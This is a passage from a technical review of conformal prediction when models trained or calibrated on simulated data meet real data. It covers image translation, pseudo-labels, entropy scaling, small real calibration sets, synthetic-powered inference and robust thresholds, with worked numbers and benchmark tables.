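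At α = 0.05, translation lowers coverage instead of raising it. CycleGAN calibration gives 94.5% coverage on lightbox and 93.7% on sunlamp, just short of the nominal 95%, while untranslated calibration exceeds 95%. The photographs and the score are the same, so the higher coverage means that the untranslated threshold is larger. Translation therefore raises the threshold a great deal at moderate α but lowers it at α = 0.05, where a few badly failed renderings determine the untranslated threshold.

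The extra coverage comes from larger disks around the keypoints. In two example photographs at α = 0.1, the median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111, which multiplies the area by 60 to 100. At α = 0.3 it grew from under 4 pixels to between 26 and 29. Because the method estimates the pose by sampling points inside the disks, larger disks also make the estimate less accurate. With CycleGAN at α = 0.1, the median position error was 11.8 cm on both sets of photographs, compared with 2.6 cm and 4.2 cm without translation. At α = 0.3 the errors were 3.3 cm and 4.9 cm, close to those without translation.

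Chenni and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate α, which gives good accuracy and still covers about 90% of the photographs. At α = 0.3 the nominal coverage is only 70%, and the surplus can be measured only because SPEED+ includes labels for its photographs. An engineer without labelled real images would have to follow the recommendation without being able to check it.

The test conditions were also favourable, because the translators learned from the test photographs themselves, though without their pose labels. Before launch, a mission might have only images from a ground facility, and lighting absent from those images could lower coverage again. There is also no formal guarantee of coverage, because nobody can measure the distance between translated and real scores without real labels.

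Translation also preserves any geometric error in the simulator. If the 3D model of the satellite is 5% too large, a translated image shows the oversized satellite with the label that was correct in simulation. The network makes no error on this image, so the threshold stays small, and on real images the sets can exclude the true distance. A milder problem occurs when the translator moves an antenna by a few pixels, so that the label no longer fits the image. This usually raises the scores and enlarges the disks.

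### Calibrating on pseudo-labels

Pseudo-calibration computes τ from real images instead of simulated ones and treats the model's own pseudo-labels as true. Siahkali and colleagues analyse this method for shifts in which each class changes in appearance but not in frequency. Such a shift can change the relation between image and label, so density ratios are not generally enough to restore coverage.

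The score is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the candidate class. Ties aside, it is negative for the top class and positive for every other class. Each pseudo-label is the top class, so a wrong one gets a lower score than the true label would have, which makes τ too small. Any finite τ is also negative, so each prediction set contains either the top class alone or nothing. Coverage therefore cannot exceed the model's accuracy on real images.

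The set misses the true label in one of two ways: it rejects the pseudo-label, which happens with probability at most α, or it accepts a wrong one. The second probability is at most the model's error rate on real images, which Siahkali and colleagues bound using simulated data:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − L_ramp − K · ρ

L_ramp is the average ramp loss on simulated images. An image contributes 1 if the model is wrong, 0 if the true class leads by at least one logit, and a value in between for a smaller lead. K is the maximum rate at which that lead can change as the image changes, and ρ is the average distance that simulated images of each class must move to match the distribution of real ones. If L_ramp is 0.10, K is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4, the bound at α = 0.1 is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60%.

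The bound correctly implies that pseudo-calibration needs an accurate model and a small shift, but it is loose. In one test at α = 0.2, measured coverage was 42%, but even a version of the bound that uses the ramp loss on the shifted images themselves guaranteed only 17%. The bound subtracts coverage for every wrong pseudo-label, although the prediction set excluded more than a quarter of them. Because ρ depends on the real images of each class, estimating it without labels requires another assumption about how appearance changes.

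To raise the threshold, Siahkali and colleagues propose source-tuned pseudo-calibration. It keeps the pseudo-label if the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, is below a cut-off. Otherwise it substitutes a class chosen at random, which usually has a higher score. The cut-off is the highest value that still gives nominal coverage on labelled source images. They prove that coverage on the target images is never lower than with plain pseudo-calibration, though it may still fall below the nominal level.

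Their tests add noise and random changes in contrast, brightness and position to small images of digits (MNIST) and objects (CIFAR), and do not use a simulator. The table gives coverage at a nominal 80%, with average set size in brackets. The last column uses true labels for the shifted images.

| Test | Original images | Pseudo-labels | Source-tuned | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong shift | 23.9% (0.4) | 33.4% (0.8) | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |
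| CIFAR-10, medium shift | 51.5% (0.9) | 49.5% (0.8) | 90.9% (3.8) | 79.8% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-10, strong shift | 30.0% (0.8) | 29.1% (0.8) | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift | 75.4% (4.5) | 42.0% (0.8) | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |

Plain pseudo-labels do worse than the original calibration set in three of the four rows. On CIFAR-100, the model was right on only about 46% of the shifted images, so no threshold derived from its own predictions could have reached 80% coverage.

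Source tuning works much better, but its coverage can land above or below the target. Coverage is too high on CIFAR-100, where the sets are more than twice as large as necessary, and on corrupted ImageNet photographs the sets averaged 508 of the 1,000 classes. A random class among 1,000 usually ranks far down the model's list, so random labels push the threshold very high. On MNIST, coverage falls far below the target because 47% of the shifted images had sets that contained the model's answer but not the true digit, too many for the random labels to offset.

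Both versions fail when the model is confidently wrong, as does PseudoCal. The model's entropy is then low, so source tuning keeps the wrong pseudo-labels, and their low scores keep the threshold low.

### Enlarging sets when the model is uncertain

Entropy can also adjust the threshold directly. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, noticed that across many datasets, higher average entropy went with lower softmax values for the true class. Their method, ECP, computes the entropy of the model's output on each unlabelled test image,

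h(x) = −Σ p(y|x) · ln p(y|x)

and takes the 1 − α quantile of these values, u. It then multiplies every softmax value by max(1, u), or by the square of that factor, before comparing it with the original cut-off. Suppose a class needs a softmax value of 0.17 to enter the set and u is 1.5. The requirement falls to 0.11 with the plain factor and to 0.076 with the squared one. An image with 0.55 for car, 0.30 for van, 0.10 for truck and 0.05 for bus gets {car, van} in the first case and {car, van, truck} in the second.

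*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) applies ECP to a fixed model and a batch of test images, but prints the rule as requiring the score times max(1, u) to be at most the threshold. With a positive nonconformity score, that rule would shrink the prediction sets as uncertainty grows, so the score has to be divided by max(1, u) instead.

A second method, EACP, also updates the network on the test images to reduce the entropy of its predictions. The table shows coverage with the squared factor at a nominal 90%, with average set size in brackets. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that its creators chose because a standard network misclassified them.

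| Test images | Ordinary conformal | ECP | EACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
| ImageNet-R | 50% (3.4) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
| ImageNet-A | 3% (3.4) | 27% (15.1) | 30% (10.1) |
| Wildlife camera images | 84% (3.9) | 88% (5.5) | 89% (5.6) |
| Satellite images of land use | 87% (6.2) | 96% (15.3) | 94% (16.4) |

Both methods come close to the nominal level or exceed it when the loss is small, but they fall far below it on the hardest images. Kasa and colleagues offer no coverage guarantee. They found that more severe shifts need a higher power of u than the square. The ideal factor depends on the scores of the true labels, so an engineer without labels cannot tell which power a given shift needs.

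ECP has no effect unless u exceeds 1. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.69 for two classes, so ECP would never enlarge the sets of a detector that only distinguishes obstacles from background. With 12 classes, an image has an entropy above 1 only if the model's top confidence is below about 80%. At α = 0.1, at least a tenth of the images must have an entropy above 1 before any set grows. ECP therefore leaves the sets unchanged for a model that is 99% confident on every real image, even if the model is right on only 60% of them.

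Adapting the network can make this worse. Self-training and entropy minimisation raise confidence even in wrong answers, so they can switch off the adjustment while it is still needed. EACP's design carries the same risk, but the method helps when accuracy improves along with confidence. Both improved on ImageNet photographs with the strongest loss of contrast, where ordinary conformal prediction covered 9% of the images, ECP 60% and EACP 87%.

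Using a signal other than the model's confidence avoids this problem. Siahkali and colleagues tested one such method, WQLCP, which trains an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct source images. The autoencoder tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images with larger errors, and WQLCP uses these errors to scale the softmax values, much as ECP uses entropy. On the strongly shifted MNIST digits, WQLCP covered 96.9% at a nominal 80%, while ECP covered 61.7%. But WQLCP's sets held 8.9 of the 10 digits on average. The reconstruction error indicates that an image is unfamiliar but doesn't measure how badly the classifier does on it.

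## Restoring coverage with a few labelled real images

The most direct way to restore coverage is to label some real images and compute the threshold from their scores. If those images are exchangeable with those the network processes in use, the usual coverage guarantee holds regardless of errors in the simulator. This works even for the satellite whose 3D model is 5% too large, because the network's distance errors show up in the real scores. The labels must then come from an independent measurement, since labels made with the faulty 3D model would repeat its error. The difficulty is labelling enough images, because a small calibration set gives an unreliable threshold or none at all.

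### How many real images it takes

A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration images at α = 0.1, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the largest score, and coverage depends heavily on which images the engineer labelled.

Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, give the exact distribution of coverage for a single calibration set. If the scores are continuous, the coverage from n independent images follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, where k is the rank of the threshold. To see why, replace each score by the share of all real images that score lower. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the share for the threshold is its coverage. Coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which has this Beta distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1) and its variance is

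k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2))

For the sizes below, mean coverage at α = 0.1 is exactly 90%, but the spread differs greatly.

| Real calibration images | Rank k | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage in the worst 5% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9.0 points | below 72% |
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | below 77% |
| 49 | 45 | 4.2 points | below 82% |
| 99 | 90 | 3.0 points | below 85% |
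| 999 | 900 | 0.9 points | below 88% |

Halving the spread takes about four times as many images. To guard against an unlucky draw, an engineer can instead set the threshold at a higher-ranked score. If the threshold is the largest of n scores, coverage falls below 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 4.7% for n = 29. So 29 real images are enough for at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the kind of PAC guarantee that Park and colleagues seek with weighted simulated images. The prediction sets are larger, however, because average coverage rises to 29/30, or 96.7%.

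These counts apply to independent images. Ninety-nine consecutive frames from one approach to a satellite may be equivalent to only a handful of independent ones. Calibrating on photographs of a mock-up restores coverage in the laboratory, but not necessarily in orbit.

### Recalibrating an X-ray diffraction system

One of the few worked examples of this remedy comes from chemistry. In powder X-ray diffraction, an instrument directs X-rays at a powdered crystal and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. The positions and heights of the peaks in the resulting pattern depend on how the atoms are arranged. *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interprets such patterns. It finds a matching crystal structure in a database, adjusts the structure's dimensions to fit the measured peaks,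 and passes the result to a neural network that predicts the crystal's formation energy. The nonconformity score is the absolute difference between this prediction and a reference energy from quantum-mechanical calculations, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom.

The team first computed the threshold from 118 database structures, which they call synthetic anchors, and got an interval of ±89.8 meV per atom at α = 0.1. Recalibrating on 49 structures that the system had derived from measured mineral patterns widened the interval to ±154.6 meV per atom. The table shows coverage on structures from measured patterns at a nominal 90%.

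| Test structures | Number | Calibrated on database structures | Calibrated on 49 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set, all | 97 | 54.6% | not tested |
| Development set, passed the system's checks | 64 | 78.1% | not tested |
| The 49 calibration structures, leaving one out | 49 | not tested | 91.8% |
| Held out | 127 | 81.1% | 95.3% |

"Leaving one out" means that the threshold for each structure comes from the other 48. Wang and colleagues warn that part of the rise from 54.6% to 91.8% comes from the choice of structures, since the 97 include failed fits, whereas the 49 all passed the system's checks. The held-out row is the fair comparison, with a 95% confidence interval for coverage of 73.4–87.0% before recalibration and 90.1–97.8% after it. The original shortfall was not due to the particular 118 anchors, since a threshold from 307 database structures still gave only 82.7%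 coverage.

How much wider the intervals became depends strongly on α:

| α | Half-width, database structures | Half-width, real structures | Held-out coverage after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 109.4 | 235.8 | 96.9% |
| 0.10 | 89.8 | 154.6 | 95.3% |
| 0.20 | 60.7 | 68.0 | 90.6% |

At α = 0.2 the real threshold is 12% larger than the simulated one, but at α = 0.05 it is more than twice as large. Most of the difference is therefore in the largest errors. At α = 0.01 the real threshold is not finite, because 49 examples are too few.

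After recalibration, held-out coverage is above nominal at every level. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger errors in the calibration set than in the held-out set, but chance could also explain it. With 49 calibration examples, coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and measuring it on 127 structures adds an error of about 2.7 points, so an excess of 5.3 points at α = 0.1 is unremarkable. The team describes the held-out result as a check on coverage, not a precise benchmark, and limits its conclusion to cases where the calibration data match the data in use.

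These results have other limitations. The intervals cover a calculated energy, which can differ from experiment by a few tens of meV per atom. The system produced a refined structure for only 127 of the 254 held-out patterns, so the coverage figures exclude the other half. The minerals may also differ chemically from the database structures, in which case some of the original loss was not caused by the move from calculated structures to measured patterns.

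Labelled real data can also improve the model. When the same team fine-tuned a classifier of crystal symmetry on 730 measured patterns, including those used to choose the final version, its accuracy on other measured patterns rose from 26.5% to 49.8%. But an engineer cannot use the same examples for training and calibration, because a model's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data. Fifty labels are probably more useful for calibration, but if there are several hundred, most may do more good in training, because going from 99 to 999 calibration examples reduces the standard deviation of coverage by only about two percentage points.

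### Why pooling real and simulated scores fails

Combining the scores from 15 real images and thousands of simulated ones into one calibration set breaks the rank argument, because the new image is exchangeable with the real images but not with the simulated ones. The simulated scores also outnumber the real ones so heavily that they almost entirely determine the threshold.

In the earlier example, simulated errors are exponential with mean 1 and real errors are exponential with mean 2. At α = 0.1, a threshold set from simulated errors alone has 68.4% coverage on real images. Adding 15 real errors to 1,000 simulated ones raises coverage only to about 68.9%. Adding 500 instead raises it to about 79%, but using those 500 real errors alone would give 90% coverage, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

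If simulated scores are generally higher than real ones, pooling them makes the sets too large. The error has no general limit in either direction, so a safe method has to let the real scores override the simulated ones.

### Synthetic-powered predictive inference

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* proposes such a method, called SPI. It uses n real scores and a much larger number N of synthetic ones, which may come from a simulator, an image generator or a related dataset. Its central device is a map from real scores to synthetic ones:

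1. Imagine the n real calibration scores and the new image's score in order. For each rank r from 1 to n+1, compute a window of ranks among the synthetic scores. If real and synthetic scores had the same distribution, the r-th smallest real score would fall in this window with probability at least 1 − β, where the engineer chooses β.
2. For a candidate label, find the rank of its score among the real scores. Map the score to the nearest synthetic score at or below it in the window for that rank. If the score lies outside the window, map it to the nearer end.
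3. Include the label if the mapped score is at most the threshold computed from the synthetic scores.

The paper proves that this is equivalent to a much simpler rule. SPI takes the synthetic threshold (strictly, the next synthetic score above it) and restricts it to a range between two of the real scores:

τ_SPI = max(S₍ₐ₎, min(τ_synthetic, S₍b₎))

Here S₍ₐ₎ and S₍b₎ are the a-th and b-th smallest real scores. The ranks a and b depend only on n, N, α and β. With n = 15, N = 1,000, α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, a is 13 and b is 15. If the 13th real score is 0.70 and the 15th is 0.88, a synthetic threshold of 0.80 stays at 0.80, one of 0.55 rises to 0.70, and one of 0.95 falls to 0.88.

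This restriction makes the guarantee possible. A new real image's score is equally likely to have any of the 16 ranks, so coverage lies between a/(n+1) and b/(n+1), here 81.25% and 93.75%, however bad the synthetic data are. These limits hold even if the engineer looks at the real scores when choosing the synthetic data, as long as the number chosen is fixed in advance. An engineer could therefore keep only the simulated lighting conditions whose scores look most like the real ones.

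A second theorem shows that coverage stays close to 1 − α when the two score distributions are similar, but its margin includes β. With β = 0.4 and α = 0.1, the theorem allows coverage as low as 50% even for identical distributions, so the limits from the ranks are more useful. Making β smaller widens the windows and loosens those limits.

The main experiments use 30 ImageNet classes, with a separate threshold for each. Each class has 15 real calibration images, 1,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion and 500 real test images. The table shows average coverage over 100 trials for two classes, with the average number of labels per prediction set in brackets.

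| Class | Nominal coverage | Real images only | Generated images only | SPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 95% | 100% (30) | 56.7% (2.3) | 94.1% (4.2) |
| Lighter | 95% | 100% (30) | 95.2% (3.9) | 96.8% (5.8) |
| Siberian husky | 90% | 94.1% (4.0) | 44.4% (1.5) | 80.4% (2.4) |
| Lighter | 90% | 94.2% (5.4) | 90.4% (3.2) | 89.6% (3.9) |

At a nominal 95%, much of SPI's large improvement over real images alone comes from accepting a slightly lower guarantee. The real-only sets contain all 30 labels because 15 images are too few for a finite threshold. Here a is 15 and b is 16, so SPI uses the largest real score or the synthetic threshold, whichever is higher. An engineer content with 93.75% coverage could use the largest real score and ignore the generated images. The real-only method does this at a nominal 90%, with sets of 4.0 labels for huskies and 5.4 for lighters. The generated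 images make the sets slightly larger but raise coverage when the 15 real scores happen to be low.

The risk is easier to see at a nominal 90%. The generated images of lighters were realistic enough for SPI to keep coverage at about 90% with smaller prediction sets. The generated images of huskies led to a threshold that was far too low, and SPI's coverage fell to its lower limit, about 14 points below the coverage from using the real images alone.

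### GESPI

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, extend the idea to a method they call GESPI. It treats conformal prediction as a black box and runs it three times: on the real data at level α, on the real data at a looser level α + ε, and on the pooled real and synthetic data at level α. It combines the three resulting sets for an input x as follows:

C(x) = C_real,α(x) ∩ (C_pooled,α(x) ∪ C_real,α+ε(x))

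The union includes every label in the looser real set, so coverage is at least 1 − α − ε for any synthetic data. The intersection keeps the result no larger than the ordinary real-only set. When all three runs use the same score, this restricts the pooled threshold to the range between the two real thresholds.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let the nine real scores be 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.57, 0.66 and 0.91, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The real-only threshold has rank ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9 and is 0.91. The looser one has rank ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8 and is 0.66. The image from the earlier examples, with softmax values of 0.55 for car, 0.30 for van, 0.10 for truck and 0.05 for bus, has simple softmax scores of 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. The real-only set is {car, van, truck} and the looser set is {car}. The result depends on the pooled threshold:

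| Pooled threshold | Pooled set | GESPI set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | empty | {car} |
| 0.74 | {car, van} | {car, van} |
| 0.97 | {car, van, truck, bus} | {car, van, truck} |

With nine real images used alone, the Beta distribution gives an average coverage of 90% with a standard deviation of 9 points. If the simulator were perfect and its images unlimited, GESPI would give an average of about 87% with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The average falls below 90% because the intersection lowers the threshold whenever the largest real score happens to be small. If simulated scores are far too low, GESPI always uses the looser real threshold, and coverage averages 80% with a standard deviation of 12 points.

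Leaving out the intersection avoids the loss that occurs with a perfect simulator, but the prediction sets can then be larger than sets built from real data alone. Bashari and colleagues prove that the miss rate of this version is at most α plus the smaller of ε and a measure of how much the synthetic data distort the result.

They suggest choosing ε in proportion to α, for example 0.2α or 0.5α, depending on how much the engineer trusts the synthetic data. With few real images, a small ε may have no effect. For example, with 19 real images and α = 0.1, the real-only rank is 18, and ε = 0.02 also gives rank 18. The two real thresholds are then equal, so the simulated data change nothing.

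They also suggest first testing whether the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data, and leaving out the synthetic data if they do. A test with 15 real images will miss many harmful differences, so the limit set by ε is still necessary. Looking at the images is no substitute, because Siberian huskies from FLUX, another image generator, looked convincing, but a threshold computed from them covered only about 60% of real huskies at a nominal 95%.

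With 15 real and 1,000 generated images per class, GESPI and SPI perform similarly. GESPI does better when there are fewer synthetic images, because its pooled threshold also uses the real scores. It also applies to error measures other than missed labels. In one experiment, GESPI used ten proteins with known structures and 1,000 synthetic ones to select which parts of a predicted protein structure to withhold as unreliable. For one protein, calibration on the real data alone withheld the entire structure, while GESPI withheld 85.6% of it and left errors in about 7%. The nominal limit on such errors was 5%, and the looser limit was 10%.

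Neither paper tests its method on rendered images or other simulated sensor data. Their experiments use generated images, photographs of other classes, medical survey records, proteins, outlier detection and comparisons of language models. The results for huskies suggest what to expect from a poor simulator. The simulated thresholds of Dolgov's more accurate pose networks covered at most 15% of the sunlamp photographs, so either method would almost always use its lower real threshold. The renderings would then contribute nothing and reduce coverage somewhat. The simulated images that Chenni and colleagues translated to look real would be more promising, since thresholds from those images already covered about 93% of the photographs at α = 0.1. Adding a few labelled photographs would provide the guarantee that translation lacks.

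### Thresholds that vary with the input

A single threshold set on real images restores coverage only on average. Where errors grow with distance, as on Dolgov's sunlamp images, the resulting radius would be too large for nearby satellites and too small for distant ones. Letting the threshold vary with the input would help, but learning how it should vary takes more labels than the minimum needed for calibration.

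Chen and Li address this with a second kind of synthetic data, in which the inputs are real and only the labels are artificial. An existing model supplies labels for a large pool of unlabelled inputs and also for a small set that already has true labels. The method learns a threshold function q(x) by minimising

L(true labels) + λ · [L(artificial labels, large pool) − L(artificial labels, small set)]

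Each L is an average loss. For 90% coverage, it penalises a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The two terms in brackets use the same labelling model on inputs from the same distribution, so they cancel on average, which removes any bias from the artificial labels. If artificial and true labels behave similarly, the bracket reduces noise by offsetting some of the chance variation in the small set.

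A separate set of examples with true labels then provides one constant γ, and the final prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q(x) + γ. Because these examples were not used to learn q, average coverage is at least 1 − α even if the artificial labels are useless. Chen and Li report more even coverage and smaller sets on eight regression benchmarks, and similar gains in predicting human ratings when language models supply the artificial labels.

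Rendered images cannot serve as the large pool, because the method requires the pool's images to come from the same distribution as the real ones. A perception team would instead have a larger model label unlabelled real images. It would also have to split its few true labels between learning q and computing γ. With 30 labels, setting aside 19 for γ at α = 0.1 would leave only 11 for learning how the threshold should vary.

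## Widening prediction sets to allow for a shift of limited size

Some teams must choose a threshold before they have any labelled real images, for example before a spacecraft's first approach. Robust conformal prediction lets them calibrate on simulated scores alone if they can supply an upper bound ε on the distance between the simulated and real score distributions. The method raises the threshold until coverage is at least 1 − α for every real distribution within that bound. The guarantee does not hold if the true shift is larger than ε.

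### Taking a higher quantile

The simplest version measures the shift by total variation distance. If this distance is at most ε, coverage on real images can fall by at most ε, so the engineer aims for coverage of 1 − α + ε in simulation by setting the threshold τ at miscoverage level α − ε instead of α. With 999 simulated scores, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, τ moves from the 900th smallest score to the 950th.

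If ε is α or more, no finite threshold guarantees the target coverage, so every prediction set must contain every label. Total variation distance does not measure how far scores move, so a distance of 0.1 allows a tenth of real images to have arbitrarily high scores.

Shifts of this size are common. In the earlier example, where errors are exponential and their mean doubles from simulation to reality, the distance is 0.25. At α = 0.1 the method returns every possible output, although doubling the threshold from 2.303 to 4.605 would give exactly 90% coverage. For Chenni and colleagues' keypoint network on the sunlamp photographs, the distance is at least 0.69. With ε set at least as large as the actual distance, the method would return every pose at any α below 0.69, even though the ordinary threshold for α = 0.05 was already high enough.

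Total variation distance belongs to a family called f-divergences. Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi derived the robust threshold for the whole family, and Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, restate it. If p and q are the densities of simulated and real scores, an f-divergence is

D_f = E_sim[f(q/p)]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation distance, and f(z) = z ln z gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose that a share β of simulated scores lies at or below some threshold. The smallest share of real scores that can lie there is

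g(β) = the smallest z in [0, 1] with β·f(z/β) + (1−β)·f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ε

The left side of the inequality is the divergence that remains if we record only whether each score is below the threshold. Discarding detail cannot increase a divergence, so no share z can violate the inequality. The engineer finds the β at which g(β) reaches 1 − α, multiplies it by 1 + 1/n to allow for the finite calibration set, and takes that quantile of the simulated scores. For total variation, g(β) is the larger of β − ε and zero, which gives the simple rule again.

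The choice of divergence strongly affects the size of the prediction sets. In the exponential example, the KL divergence is 1 − ln 2 = 0.307. At α = 0.1 this requires the 99.8% quantile of the simulated scores, a threshold of 6.30, which covers 95.7% of real scores. The sets are larger than necessary but finite, and computing them requires only 546 simulated scores. The threshold is finite because KL divergence penalises very large density ratios, which excludes the extreme distributions that total variation permits.

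*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) points out that f-divergences cannot describe a shift in which real data produce scores that never occur in simulation. For example, the KL divergence is infinite if the real camera causes errors larger than any the simulator can produce.

### Letting scores move

In the exponential example, each score doubles. The Wasserstein distance suits this kind of change because it measures how far scores have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Doubling moves each score by its original value, so the distance here equals the mean simulated score, which is 1.

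*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses this distance to bound the coverage gap averaged over all α from 0 to 1. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative curves, so the average gap is at most that distance times the highest density of the simulated scores. In the example, the distance and the highest density are both 1, so the bound is 100 percentage points, which is useless. A tighter bound weights the area by the density at each point and gives the true average, 17 points. But the loss at α = 0.1 is 21.6 points, so even an exact average is a poor guide to the loss at a single threshold.

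*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) instead bounds the coverage gap at a single threshold, including both excess and lost coverage. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) extends the approach to coverage at individual inputs, using the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. Computing that distance requires labelled real data.

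Aolaritei and colleagues use a related measure, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. It allows every simulated score to move by up to r, and then allows a share ε of the scores to take any value. With r = 0, this is the total variation case. Outside that share ε, each real score is at most r larger than the simulated score it is paired with. So if 1 − α + ε of the simulated scores lie below t, at least 1 − α of the real scores lie below t + r. The robust threshold is therefore the 1 − α + ε quantile of the simulated scores, plus r.

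Many pairs of r and ε can describe the same shift, because the further scores are allowed to move, the fewer need to be replaced. In the exponential example, the smallest valid ε for a given r is e^(−r)/4. The table shows the resulting thresholds at α = 0.1, assuming a large calibration set.

| Permitted movement r | Share replaced ε | Threshold | Real coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | infinite | 100% |
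| 1.00 | 0.092 | 5.82 | 94.6% |
| 1.61 | 0.050 | 4.61 | 90.0% |
| 2.30 | 0.025 | 4.89 | 91.3% |
| 3.00 | 0.012 | 5.44 | 93.4% |

The best pair of r and ε recovers the ideal threshold, but finding that pair takes detailed knowledge of the shift. Guessing values that are too low removes the protection. For example, an engineer who assumed r = 1 and ε = 0.05 would get a threshold of 4.00 and coverage of 86.4%.

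Aolaritei and colleagues also prove that a limit of this kind on images and labels carries over to the scores. If the score changes by at most k for each unit of change in the image and label, the scores may move by up to k·r. They tested the method on handwritten digits, ImageNet and photographs from wildlife cameras, but not on a move from simulation to reality.

A better distance also cannot make a bad model's prediction sets small. Even with a valid 90% guarantee on the sunlamp photographs, Dolgov's cones would be almost useless for navigation.

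### Tests on simulated robots

Most tests of robust conformal prediction in robotics concern a robot's motion rather than its perception, but they show how the method behaves when engineers know ε.

Zhao and colleagues study runtime verification, which predicts during a task whether the robot will meet its requirements. They express each requirement as a margin that is positive when the robot meets it. In their direct method, the nonconformity score is the predicted margin minus the actual one, so subtracting the threshold from a new prediction gives a lower limit on the actual margin.

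Their first test concerns the altitude of a simulated F-16. They added random noise to one simulated flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The estimated total variation distance was 0.142, so the robust method calibrated at about 94% for a target of 80%. Over 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights, the direct method met the target only with the robust threshold.

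They also tried indirect methods, which bound the error in each condition at each moment and combine the bounds into a limit on the overall margin. With these methods, even the ordinary threshold met the 80% target, because combining worst cases already makes the limit conservative. A system may therefore reach its target under shift because other parts of the calculation are conservative.

The second test used a simulated Franka robot arm, which had to show a small box to a human inspector at moderate speed and then put it down. The shift moved the range of starting positions by 1 cm along each horizontal axis, and the team excluded trials in which the arm failed to place the box. The indirect methods again exceeded 80%. This was a mild test, because the estimated distance for the direct method was only 0.051 and an ordinary threshold could therefore have lost at most about five points.

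Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, imposed larger shifts. Reachability analysis computes a region that should contain a system's whole path over a set period. They trained a neural network to predict the path from the starting state, computed every path the network could predict, and widened the resulting region by a robust threshold. The score is the largest scaled prediction error over all time steps and state components, so one threshold covers the entire path.

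The calibration set contained 10,000 simulated paths. A second simulator with more random noise stood in for the real system. The table shows how often the second system's score fell below the threshold.

| System | Target | Permitted distance ε | Estimated distance | Ordinary threshold | Robust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.15 | 0.145 | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter | 70% | 0.25 | 0.240 | 49.6% | 80.5% |
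| Unstable oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 0.209 | 55.7% | 95.9% |

Only the robust threshold met the coverage targets, and it met all of them. The targets had to be low because no finite threshold can guarantee even 75% coverage at a total variation distance of 0.25. The robust threshold exceeded them by 9 to 19 points because it is set for the worst possible loss at its calibration level, and the actual loss was much smaller in the tail. For the oscillator, the ordinary threshold lost about 21 points of coverage, nearly all that the distance allows, but the robust threshold, calibrated at 99.5%, lost fewer than four.

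For the quadcopter, the final regions contained all 10,000 test paths even with the ordinary threshold, because the geometric calculation widened them further. For the oscillator, the ordinary region contained only 56.5% of paths.

Another way to keep the sets small is to reduce the shift before allowing for it. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Environments Shift* for a robot moving among other agents. They assume that the shift depends on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how the agents' movements, or the scores themselves, vary with that quantity. During operation, it generates calibration data for the observed value, and a robust threshold allows for the generator's remaining errors. In a simulator of moving agents, a planner calibrated this way had fewer safety violations than one calibrated on a single fixed dataset.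 They found that the robust threshold was necessary even when the generated data were close to those met in operation.

A spacecraft could similarly render calibration images for its current distance and lighting. ε would then only need to cover errors in how the renderer draws foil and shadows.

### Where the value of ε comes from

In these experiments, the researchers could measure the shift because they had both systems. Zhao and colleagues computed scores for 800 paths from each one, fitted a smooth density to each set of scores, and integrated half the absolute difference between the densities. Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 paths from each system. Zhao and colleagues present the estimate as a way to validate their algorithms and suggest that ε is a tuning parameter in practice.

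For a perception model, the same procedure requires labelled real images, because each real score is computed from a true label. Anyone with 800 such images can calibrate on them directly, without guessing ε or widening the prediction sets to cover the worst case.

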